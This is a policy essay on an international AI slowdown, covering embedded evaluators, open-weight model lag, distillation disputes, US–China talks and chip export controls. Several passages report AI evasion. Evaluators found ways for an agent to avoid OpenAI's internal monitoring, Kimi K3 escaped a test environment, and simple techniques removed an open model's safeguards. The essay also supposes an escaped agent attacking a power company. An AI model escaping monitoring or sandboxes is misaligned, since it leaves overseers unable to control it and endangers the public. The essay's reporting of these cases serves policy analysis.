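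OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, introduced Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. They work in a secure space on the company's premises. The protocols cover disputes, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the publication of findings. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research had already used deeper access to test, over three weeks, how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. METR reported in October that they had found several ways for an agent to escape notice. When the test began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, but it now monitors every run of its most capable models.

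That is good evidence that outsiders can find problems and get a willing company to fix them. A company that wants to cheat is a harder test, and the comparison with banking is weaker there because bank supervisors have legal powers and a bank can't send them away, whereas AI evaluators are there by invitation. A developer under pressure could narrow their access, delay a report or end the arrangement. Rivals would notice if evaluators left suddenly, but they might learn little if a developer quietly reduced the evaluators' access.

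If the same group worked inside several companies, it could compare them without the companies exchanging plans, like the common auditor that Felstead finds easier to defend in court. METR is a natural candidate because Amodei named it as an example and OpenAI has already let it in. But evaluators can verify a slowdown only if there is a limit to check. The 60-to-90-day wait in Amodei's proposed law would provide one, since evaluators could record when a model was ready and when it began helping to build its successor. Someone would still have to define a "much stronger" model, and a developer in a hurry would have an incentive to call its next model a modest improvement.

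## Open-weight releases by developers outside an agreement

Evaluators inside OpenAI or Anthropic have no control over what a company in Beijing publishes. On October 23, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps. On November 4 it put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the model 55 points. That was two more than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. No earlier open-weight model had done so well against the frontier.

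Moonshot had not promised not to do this. But if the leading American companies had agreed at the start of September to stop at the level of Fable 5.1, their newest model, the release would have given everyone else a model at that level nine weeks later.

### What a release does to a slowdown

A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses these options, because people can copy the model and run it on machines that nobody monitors, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. If companies discover during a slowdown that an ability is more dangerous than they thought, they can withdraw their own models, but nobody can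 withdraw an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but someone who has the weights can often reverse that training easily. Sometimes just trying again is enough, as AISI's testers found when DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some hacking tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got around the safeguards of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The paper was published through Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but TechInformed reported that British and American government testers also found that the safeguards on Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

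The developer of GLM-5.3 closely resembles the hypothetical company D, the outsider whose weak safeguards gave its rivals a reason to relax their own. *Open-weight models*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

A release also gives every non-party a model to build on. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from a huge body of text. K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without limiting its abilities solved 90.5 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and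 says it cut its hacking skills*. K3's weights had been public for about three months by then, so another developer with enough compute and skill could have attempted the same improvement.

Some American companies already build on Moonshot's work. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor used Kimi to help make its coding agent, and that the startup Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate early training data for its own model. A government or company outside a slowdown could do the same without repeating the leaders' research, or even Moonshot's.

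Size limits who can use these models, at least for a while. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory, so most users need to rent servers. Parties to an agreement could ask server rental companies to watch for abuse. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

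The companies that hold back also lose customers. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes the head of the software company Kong as saying that open-weight use has surged because flagship models are "too expensive". Leading companies can normally justify a high price with a better product. During a slowdown they would have to cut prices or lose customers, and their investors would have another reason to oppose the agreement.

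### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by counting the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached a given score to when the weights of a model with the same score became public. The scores come from an Artificial Analysis index that puts models of different ages on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by December 3, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

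Other well-known models had similar lags. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Ergo, which Amazon released on December 1, was 175 days behind but became the leading American open-weight model.

Epoch AI instead calculates an average lag over time. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and measured how long it had been since the frontier was no better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, they resampled the data many times and re-estimated every model's ability each time. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. The average lag was four months by this generous standard, and six months when they required the open-weight model to have a higher score outright.

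Both methods probably understate the lag. Leading developers keep some models private, so the real frontier is ahead of what outsiders can test. Developers of open-weight models may also tune them to well-known benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at roughly 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions.

Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a more recent figure, for GLM-5.3. The gap is widest on the hardest tasks. In a joint British and American test, K3 failed all 41 tasks that required it to run code of its choice by exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest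 proprietary models succeeded on 20 of them on average, according to TechInformed.

For planning a slowdown, it is reasonable to estimate that outsiders lag the leaders by three or four months in general ability and six or seven months in hacking. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between generations of models is therefore about as long as K3.1 Pro's lag. If each wait delayed the leaders by its full length while outsiders kept their pace, the leaders' advantage in general ability could disappear after one or two waits, and their advantage in hacking after about three.

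A lead of a few months can still be valuable if companies use it well. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only trusted defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated attacks unaided. Fasano and colleagues recount that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The defenders had about five months before similar abilities became available to everyone with GLM-5.3.

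### Distillation and the September accusations

The lag is short partly because followers can distill the leaders' models, which means training their own models on the leaders' answers to a large number of questions. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 percent on a difficult mathematics competition. A version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6 percent. A much smaller version scored only 28.9 percent, so distillation can't give a small model all of a large model's abilities.

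Distillation doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, were enough to distill R1. The Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer get close to the frontier with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A developer that distills also has to do much of its own reinforcement learning.

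American companies had complained about this for months. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. In a joint warning on September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused the same three companies, as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The agencies said the companies spread their requests over many routes and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026).

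China's foreign ministry replied the next day that the United States should stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models, and using fraudulent accounts is harder to defend.

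It is less clear how much Chinese developers owe to distillation. The American agencies called it the "core" of the companies' strategy, CyberScoop reported. China's foreign ministry instead credited the country's technological self-reliance, according to Chan. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation makes the last, expensive step to the frontier cheaper but doesn't explain the whole Chinese lead in open models.

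K3 fits that middle position. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3. In that time, Moonshot could have used it to refine a nearly finished model but could hardly have used it to build one.

### What the lag means for a pause of six, twelve or twenty-four months

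If followers learn from the leaders, slowing the leaders should slow the followers too. Epoch AI distinguishes three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: having its own ideas, copying the leaders' ideas, and training on the leaders' outputs. Only its own ideas can put it ahead. During a pause, the leaders would produce no new models to learn from and fewer new ideas to copy. An outsider trying to overtake them would have to rely on its own research, with less compute than they have.

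But this effect mostly begins after outsiders have caught up. The leaders' existing models would stay on sale during a pause, and followers could keep learning from them. The pause might even make this easier, because the models they were trying to match would stop improving. The leaders could reserve their best models for selected customers, but they would then lose still more sales.

The table shows the outsiders' position at the end of the pause if the leaders stop completely, measured in months of progress at the old pace. In one case, outsiders improve at the old pace throughout. In the other, they do so until they catch up with the leaders and then slow to a third of that pace, which is an invented figure.

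| Length of pause | Lag of 4 months, old pace throughout | Lag of 4 months, slower after drawing level | Lag of 7 months, old pace throughout | Lag of 7 months, slower after drawing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 ahead | 0.7 ahead | 1 behind | 1 behind |
| 12 months | 8 ahead | 2.7 ahead | 5 ahead | 1.7 ahead |
| 24 months | 20 ahead | 6.7 ahead | 17 ahead | 5.7 ahead |

A six-month pause looks feasible on any of these assumptions. The outcome of a one-year pause depends heavily on how much outsiders rely on the leaders. If outsiders slow down as assumed, the signatories finish two or three months behind, which they could probably make up. Few companies would pause for a year if outsiders didn't slow down. A two-year pause leaves outsiders well ahead in every case, so it would need their cooperation or some other limit on what they can do.

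Outsiders who kept the old pace would need eight months to close a four-month lag if the leaders halved their speed, compared with four months if the leaders stopped entirely.

These figures could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. American export controls on chips may keep Chinese developers below their old pace. But frustrated researchers and investors could leave the paused companies for outsiders. Outsiders could also use their own models to speed up their research, which would make them less dependent on the leaders.

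### What kind of spoiler Moonshot would be

No agreement limits how fast anyone may develop AI, so Moonshot is currently a non-party rather than a spoiler. It would become an outside spoiler if it kept publishing frontier models once such an agreement existed, knowing that this would defeat the agreement's purpose. Its behavior so far suggests it would be a limited spoiler.

Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, saying that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin reported that this lowered the model's score on a test of exploiting software flaws from 90.5 to 81 percent. The change dropped it below DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7 percent on the same test by Moonshot's count.

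Moonshot made a small sacrifice, giving up about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and someone with suitable data could probably train some of the missing skill back in. Its motives may have been mixed, since K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. But it acted without a treaty or a legal order, which is some evidence that socialization through norms and reproach can work on such a developer.

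Commercial interest can have a similar effect. Alibaba has published the weights of several Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, as available only through Alibaba's own service. The same is true of Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, although Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 2024 essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1, according to Epoch AI. These companies seem to publish weights when doing so helps them win users, and to withhold them when a model is valuable enough to sell.

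During a pause, outsiders who caught up with the leaders may have more to gain from keeping their weights private. This would reduce the number of dangerous models that nobody can recall, but it wouldn't slow anyone down. Alibaba, for example, has kept Qwen3-Max's weights private, so it can withdraw the model or ban a user who misuses it, but it can still race to build more capable models.

Restraint by Moonshot achieves little unless Zhipu and DeepSeek match it. China's national leaders could also decide that open weights serve the country's interests, whatever Moonshot prefers. Beijing's city government publicized the release of K3. Stedman would call the Chinese government a patron, and in that case an offer to Moonshot alone might accomplish nothing.

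### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights have a strong argument against slowdowns. If the most advanced companies agree to slow down together, they keep their positions, and cheap open-weight models become their main remaining competition. Without those models, a handful of firms would decide who may use advanced AI and at what price.

Independence matters to users as well. An organization that runs its own copy of a model can keep its data private, adapt the model to its needs and rely on it staying the same, as AISI points out. Anthropic's customers had no such assurance when the company suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes two organizations that did not need a large company's permission: a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost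 no commercial market, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and released everything.

Open weights also help people defend computer systems, and some safety research, including part of AISI's, is impossible without them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics within a week as a criminal group can.

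Much of this case would still hold under an agreement that restricted only the most capable models. The Māori speech models are nowhere near the frontier, and researchers can learn a great deal from models that are a year old. The security argument is weaker at the frontier, since Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview without giving it to attackers. But Anthropic chose those defenders itself, which is the kind of power that supporters of open weights object to. An agreement could address part of that objection by letting an independent body decide who gets early access.

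### Restrictions and a safe harbor

The American government has so far avoided strict limits. According to Mozilla, it debated a ban and decided against one. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risks leaves out open models.

A ban on Chinese open-weight models would reduce American dependence on models that a rival power might influence, although companies such as DoorDash, which Fortune reports uses Kimi for lower-level work, would have to replace them. It would do less to sustain a slowdown, because attackers and foreign developers could still download the weights. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban worked partly because a country could escape it by joining the protocol. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, could not escape a ban based on nationality by training its models more carefully. Access to the American market would be a more useful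 incentive if it depended on developers' conduct, such as removing dangerous training material or waiting before publishing weights.

Another proposal is an American safe harbor for open weights, meaning legal protection for developers who publish models under set conditions. It could give companies a domestic alternative to Kimi and bring American publishers under common safety rules. But a downloaded American model is no easier to recall than a Chinese one, so the conditions would have to include a limit on capability. A model like Amazon's Ergo adds little danger when the stronger K3.1 Pro is already available, so a safe harbor could cover models no more capable than those already public. If it also covered frontier models, it would protect the releases most likely to break a slowdown.

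## The United States and China outside each other's agreements

An American safe harbor would set conditions only for American publishers. Moonshot and Zhipu are under the Chinese government's authority, so a slowdown can't cover them unless that government agrees to it. Likewise, a foreign agreement can't restrain OpenAI or Anthropic without the US government's consent. Either government could end a worldwide slowdown alone, which makes both of them veto players in Cunningham's terms. So far they have mostly stayed out of the AI agreements that other countries drafted.

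### What each government declined to sign

| Text | United States | China | Who else stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | The United Kingdom |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Most other countries that attended |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Google and Meta, among others |

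In Paris in 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain complained that the statement was vague about global governance and had too little on national security. At A Coruña, in Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The Dutch defense minister said governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma, since they wanted limits but feared binding themselves while their adversaries stayed free.

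None of these texts limits how fast anyone may develop AI. The Paris statement called for open, inclusive and ethical AI, and the A Coruña declaration affirmed that humans remain responsible for weapons that use it. The Paris Call promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. Refusing to sign therefore undermined very little and doesn't make a government a spoiler.

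Both powers later accepted similar ideas from each other. On November 19, nine months after A Coruña, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports the account of the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The agreement goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments had also agreed in September to warn each other about AI incidents, six weeks before they stayed out of a Paris Call containing much the same promise. They may dislike being bound by other countries' texts more than they dislike the contents. But these promises were easy to make, and they are weak evidence of whether either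 government would accept a limit that required it to give something up.

### How they answered the calls to slow down

American officials responded to Amodei's September essay mainly by citing competition with China. Three days after it appeared, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said the companies should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports both remarks, along with Amodei's admission to CBS News that China was the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. On the day of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times, in *‘Under human control’* (2026), took this to mean that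 he still opposed guardrails. In Shenzhen he spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Johnson's argument is sound against a long American pause that China doesn't join, because those outside it would soon catch up. It doesn't work against a joint slowdown, which is what the companies said they wanted. But a joint slowdown is impossible while the US government refuses to discuss one.

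In China, the harshest answers came from the Global Times, an English-language newspaper owned by the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Qi that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) quotes Zhang Xiaorong, the director of a Beijing technology research institute, as saying that the leading companies wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University predicted that testing and audit requirements would slow the leaders less than their competitors.

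The newspaper also pointed to Anthropic's purchases of compute. The company had recently agreed to spend $35 billion with the cloud provider Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, another cloud provider, and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. Those contracts show that Anthropic expects to keep growing. They don't prove that Amodei was insincere, because a company also needs compute to serve customers, and he had asked for slower progress in capabilities, not a halt. But a reader in Beijing has little reason to assume he was sincere, because in the same essay he asked Washington to tighten chip controls on China and said that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

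These analysts do not speak for the Chinese government. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and that everyone should promote open and inclusive development. The Global Times printed that remark twice and described the question behind it differently each time. In Qi's article, Guo was responding to the "slow down" narrative. Two days later, the newspaper wrote that the question had been about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. If the second version is right, Guo may have been objecting to the description of China as a threat and expressing no view on the pace of AI development.

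Ten days later Xi said in Washington that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", and in Shenzhen he asked for coordination on safety. Official Chinese policy is more favorable to safety talks than the Global Times or the White House is, although China would give up nothing by talking and would look responsible. Neither government offered in any of these statements to slow down if the other did.

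### The September visit and the incident channel

The two governments held their first AI dialogue of Trump's second term during trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the visit, which lasted from September 23 to 25, both sides announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and another round of dialogue in November, and promised to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

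Such a channel could help if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and broke into an American power company. American officials would have to decide quickly whether this was an accident or an attack, and an early warning from Beijing would make an accident more believable. Kydd and Walter's model of sabotage centers on this doubt about intent.

Each government decides what it reports, however, and neither can check what the other leaves out. By mid-November, with that month's dialogue still to come, Bessent was saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about its own models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An existing channel may also go unused when relations are bad.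 In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

The channel's main value as a step toward a slowdown is that officials who deal with AI risk on both sides will get to know each other. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that working-level contacts could make the relationship more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy. The two presidents have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Their trade truce runs only until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so a quarrel over tariffs could easily end the AI talks too.

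### Who gets to call whom a spoiler

If the United States organized a slowdown and China stayed out, American officials would probably call China a spoiler. Newman and Richmond (2006) argue in *Challenges to peacebuilding* that calling a group a spoiler can be a way for one side to continue the conflict, or for outsiders to advance their own interests.

Newman and Richmond argue that international sponsors of peace agreements tend to bring the same package to every war: elections, free markets, human rights and the rule of law. The sponsors then describe anyone who obstructs it as a spoiler. But the package may be unfair to some of the parties, and people whose actions look like sabotage to a mediator may believe they are legitimately trying to change a bad deal. Newman and Richmond therefore want analysts to start from the disputants' own view of the conflict, and they treat spoiling as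 a tactic that any party might use. At their project's workshops, some participants disagreed and thought spoilers were easy to identify by their stance against the peace process, while others thought the label mostly reflected who held power.

The record in AI partly supports the critics. In February 2025 China signed the Paris statement, while the United States refused and argued publicly against the thinking behind it. Hardly anyone in Washington would have accepted the label "spoiler" for refusing a text that Americans thought was bad. China should be judged the same way if it declines a slowdown that American companies designed, especially one whose leading advocate wants democracies to coordinate first and China to join last.

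In Newman and Richmond's collection, Karin Aggestam finds it hard to tell spoiling from tough negotiating, or deliberate spoiling from harm that a party causes while pursuing something else. If China rejected a first draft and kept training models, it might be bargaining for better terms. Roger Mac Ginty's chapter suggests that negotiating with potential spoilers helped in Northern Ireland. Peace initiatives between 1972 and 1993 left out groups that could make any settlement unworkable, and all of them failed. The 1990s process deliberately included those groups and produced an agreement that violent opponents couldn't prevent. Mac Ginty also credits penalties for violence and the absence of foreign sponsors and of sources of wealth such as diamonds. The United States and China can each make a slowdown unworkable more easily than any paramilitary group could wreck a settlement in Northern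 Ireland.

### What a freeze would offer the follower

Whether China's objection is fair depends on what a slowdown would freeze. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are roughly four months behind the frontier. Suppose a follower is that far behind the leader and could keep up the leader's pace without a slowdown.

| Rule for both countries | What happens to the follower |
|---|---|
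| Everyone stops at once | It stays four months behind for as long as the agreement lasts |
| Everyone goes at half speed | It reaches each new level eight months after the leader, up from four |
| Nobody may pass the leader's present level | It draws level after about four months |

The first rule resembles the nuclear treaty, which locked in the ranking of nuclear powers as of 1967. India refused to join partly for this reason. The half-speed rule also doubles the time that the leader alone has each new ability, even though the rule sounds fair. A common ceiling is closer to the Montreal Protocol's grace period for poorer countries. It would be the easiest rule for China to accept and the hardest for Washington, because the United States would have to wait while its lead disappeared.

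A follower could still gain from the first rule. An accident with an American model could hurt China too, and a freeze would stop the gap from widening. How much China would value this depends on how its leaders expect the gap to change without an agreement. Holding the gap at four months would appeal to them if they expected to be a year behind by 2028, but if they expected to overtake the United States by then, they would see the agreement as preserving the American lead.

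Each side's public claims fit badly with its position. The Global Times cites the Stanford AI Index's finding of a 2.7 percent performance gap between the best American and Chinese models as a sign that China is catching up. That progress gives China a reason to refuse a freeze, but with a gap this small, a freeze would lock in little American advantage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that tighter controls on chips and distillation could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. If Chinese leaders believed that, they should be asking for a freeze, and American negotiators should be wondering why they would grant one.

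### What Stedman's defenders can reply

Stedman's rules prevent much of the misuse that the critics describe. He requires an agreement before there can be a spoiler, so neither China nor the United States can be one while no slowdown agreement exists.

If China's developers overtook American companies that had stopped under an agreement, the slowdown would end whether or not the agreement was fair. But unfairness does affect the remedy. A party with an honest complaint about its share is a limited spoiler, for which Stedman recommends inducement, and the easiest inducement may be to rewrite the terms.

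Custodians can also test a complaint without settling who is right, as Akashi did with the Khmer Rouge's demands. The signatories of a slowdown could offer China a common ceiling or a share in writing the rules. Acceptance would suggest that China's real concern was fairness, while new demands after each concession would suggest that it was greedy in Stedman's sense. The test works equally well on the United States: if a unilateral pause won't satisfy it, the signatories could ask what terms would.

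Newman and Richmond concede that accommodation cannot settle every conflict and that some groups benefit from prolonging one. The government in Washington or Beijing might be such a group if it believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest. Xi and Trump both clearly want to win, but nothing either has said about AI shows that he holds a view that extreme.

### Chip controls as coercion

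The United States already uses coercion against Chinese AI developers, though not to bring China into a slowdown. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chinese companies may buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a license.

For years these rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in data centers in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. On November 15, 2026, the bureau announced a rule to close that route. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026), and it took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

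According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters of advanced chips now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters, or a parent company, in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Frontier developers train on tens of thousands of chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license.

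Anthropic presents the most detailed case that the controls have slowed China. It cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at top Chinese developers have called the shortage of compute a chief constraint. A separate study estimated that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls.

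Anthropic competes with these developers and has long lobbied for the controls, so it has an interest in the conclusion. It dismisses Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile as attempts to influence American policy, and a skeptic could dismiss Anthropic's own claims for the same reason. The executives' complaints are better evidence, though executives who want chips or subsidies also have a reason to complain.

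But after four years of controls, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot published it. Anthropic attributes such results to talent, distillation, smuggling and offshore data centers. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If Anthropic is right, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but gaps in enforcement have kept the American lead to months. The forecast of 12 to 24 months assumes that Washington can close those gaps and stop distillation, which it hasn't yet done.

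A longer lead would make a slowdown without China more practical. American companies that were 18 months ahead could stop for a year and still be in front, which they can't do with a lead of four months. This would be a departing-train strategy, in which the signatories go ahead while the controls protect them from the party left behind. Anthropic also thinks that safety talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. But the strategy worked in Cambodia after the Khmer Rouge had lost its patrons' support, and China has no patron whose support it could lose. Pausing would also shrink the lead, which American officials want to keep.

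It is harder to say whether the controls make Beijing more willing to join an agreement. They might do so by persuading Chinese leaders that China will fall further behind without one. They have not stopped China from talking to the United States, since Xi met Trump on the day the new rule took effect.

There are stronger reasons to think that the present controls make China less ready. Coercion of the kind Stedman recommends comes with a demand, but no promise China could make about the pace of AI would currently get the chip controls lifted, so the controls give it no reason to make one. They also encourage China to build its own chips. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200 while they developed their own supply, although he thought they were "probably many years behind". Anthropic replies, correctly, that Beijing was spending heavily on chips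 well before the controls began, but the controls can still speed up an existing program. The more China succeeds in making its own chips, the less the United States will be able to get in exchange for lifting the controls.

China can also retaliate. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need, and Washington was still trying to restore the supply in September 2026. Carrying out the American threat can therefore hurt both countries, which by Barrett's reasoning makes the threat less credible.

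If Washington did want to trade, offering access to rented compute would be safer than offering chips. If China later left the agreement, a data center in Malaysia could cut off its Chinese customers, while chips already in Shenzhen would stay there. The November rule restricts this kind of access through licenses, which officials could grant to developers that accepted limits. The Treasury helped write the rule, and its secretary speaks for the administration on the AI talks, so officials could link the rule to the talks without much bureaucratic trouble. There is no sign yet that anyone plans to do so.

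### Would China sign and cheat?

Many American opponents of a joint slowdown think China would sign an agreement and secretly continue development. Richmond's chapter in *Challenges to peacebuilding* uses the term "devious objectives" for this kind of behavior, in which a party joins a peace process for benefits such as time to regroup, recognition or relief from sanctions, and has no intention of compromising. China could gain all of these from a slowdown, and perhaps chips as well.

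China's record of keeping its promises is mixed. That record is more relevant than the smuggling and the fraudulent accounts used for distillation, which come up more often as evidence. Those show that Chinese companies will evade American rules, but China never accepted those rules, and at least one of the alleged smugglers helped found an American company. In 2015 Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets through hacking. Chinese intrusions fell, although the security firm FireEye found that the decline had begun about a year earlier, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. Chinese factories also violated the Montreal Protocol, but China's compliance improved after scientists traced the gas and Beijing shut the factories down.

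Chinese analysts suspect the United States of the same plan. Ma told the Global Times that no American company would really slow down and that "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". Beijing can also point out that the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied, and has twice announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. A Chinese negotiator has to consider that the next president might cancel any agreement the current one signs.

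Both suspicions rule out an agreement that relies on each government's word, as the incident channel does, but they leave other kinds of agreement possible. They also make it more important that both countries benefit every year from complying, because a country that received its whole reward at the start would have little reason to stay.

### Countries in between

A deal between Washington and Beijing could push development into countries that hadn't joined it, much as CFC production might have moved to countries outside the Montreal Protocol. Developers have already turned to data centers in Southeast Asia for compute they couldn't get at home. American officials evidently expect more of this. The November rule cites the risk of diversion and also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying customers with American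 headquarters.

That exclusion would leave a gap in a slowdown. An American company could build a large data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company could, so a law that limited training would have to apply to American companies abroad.

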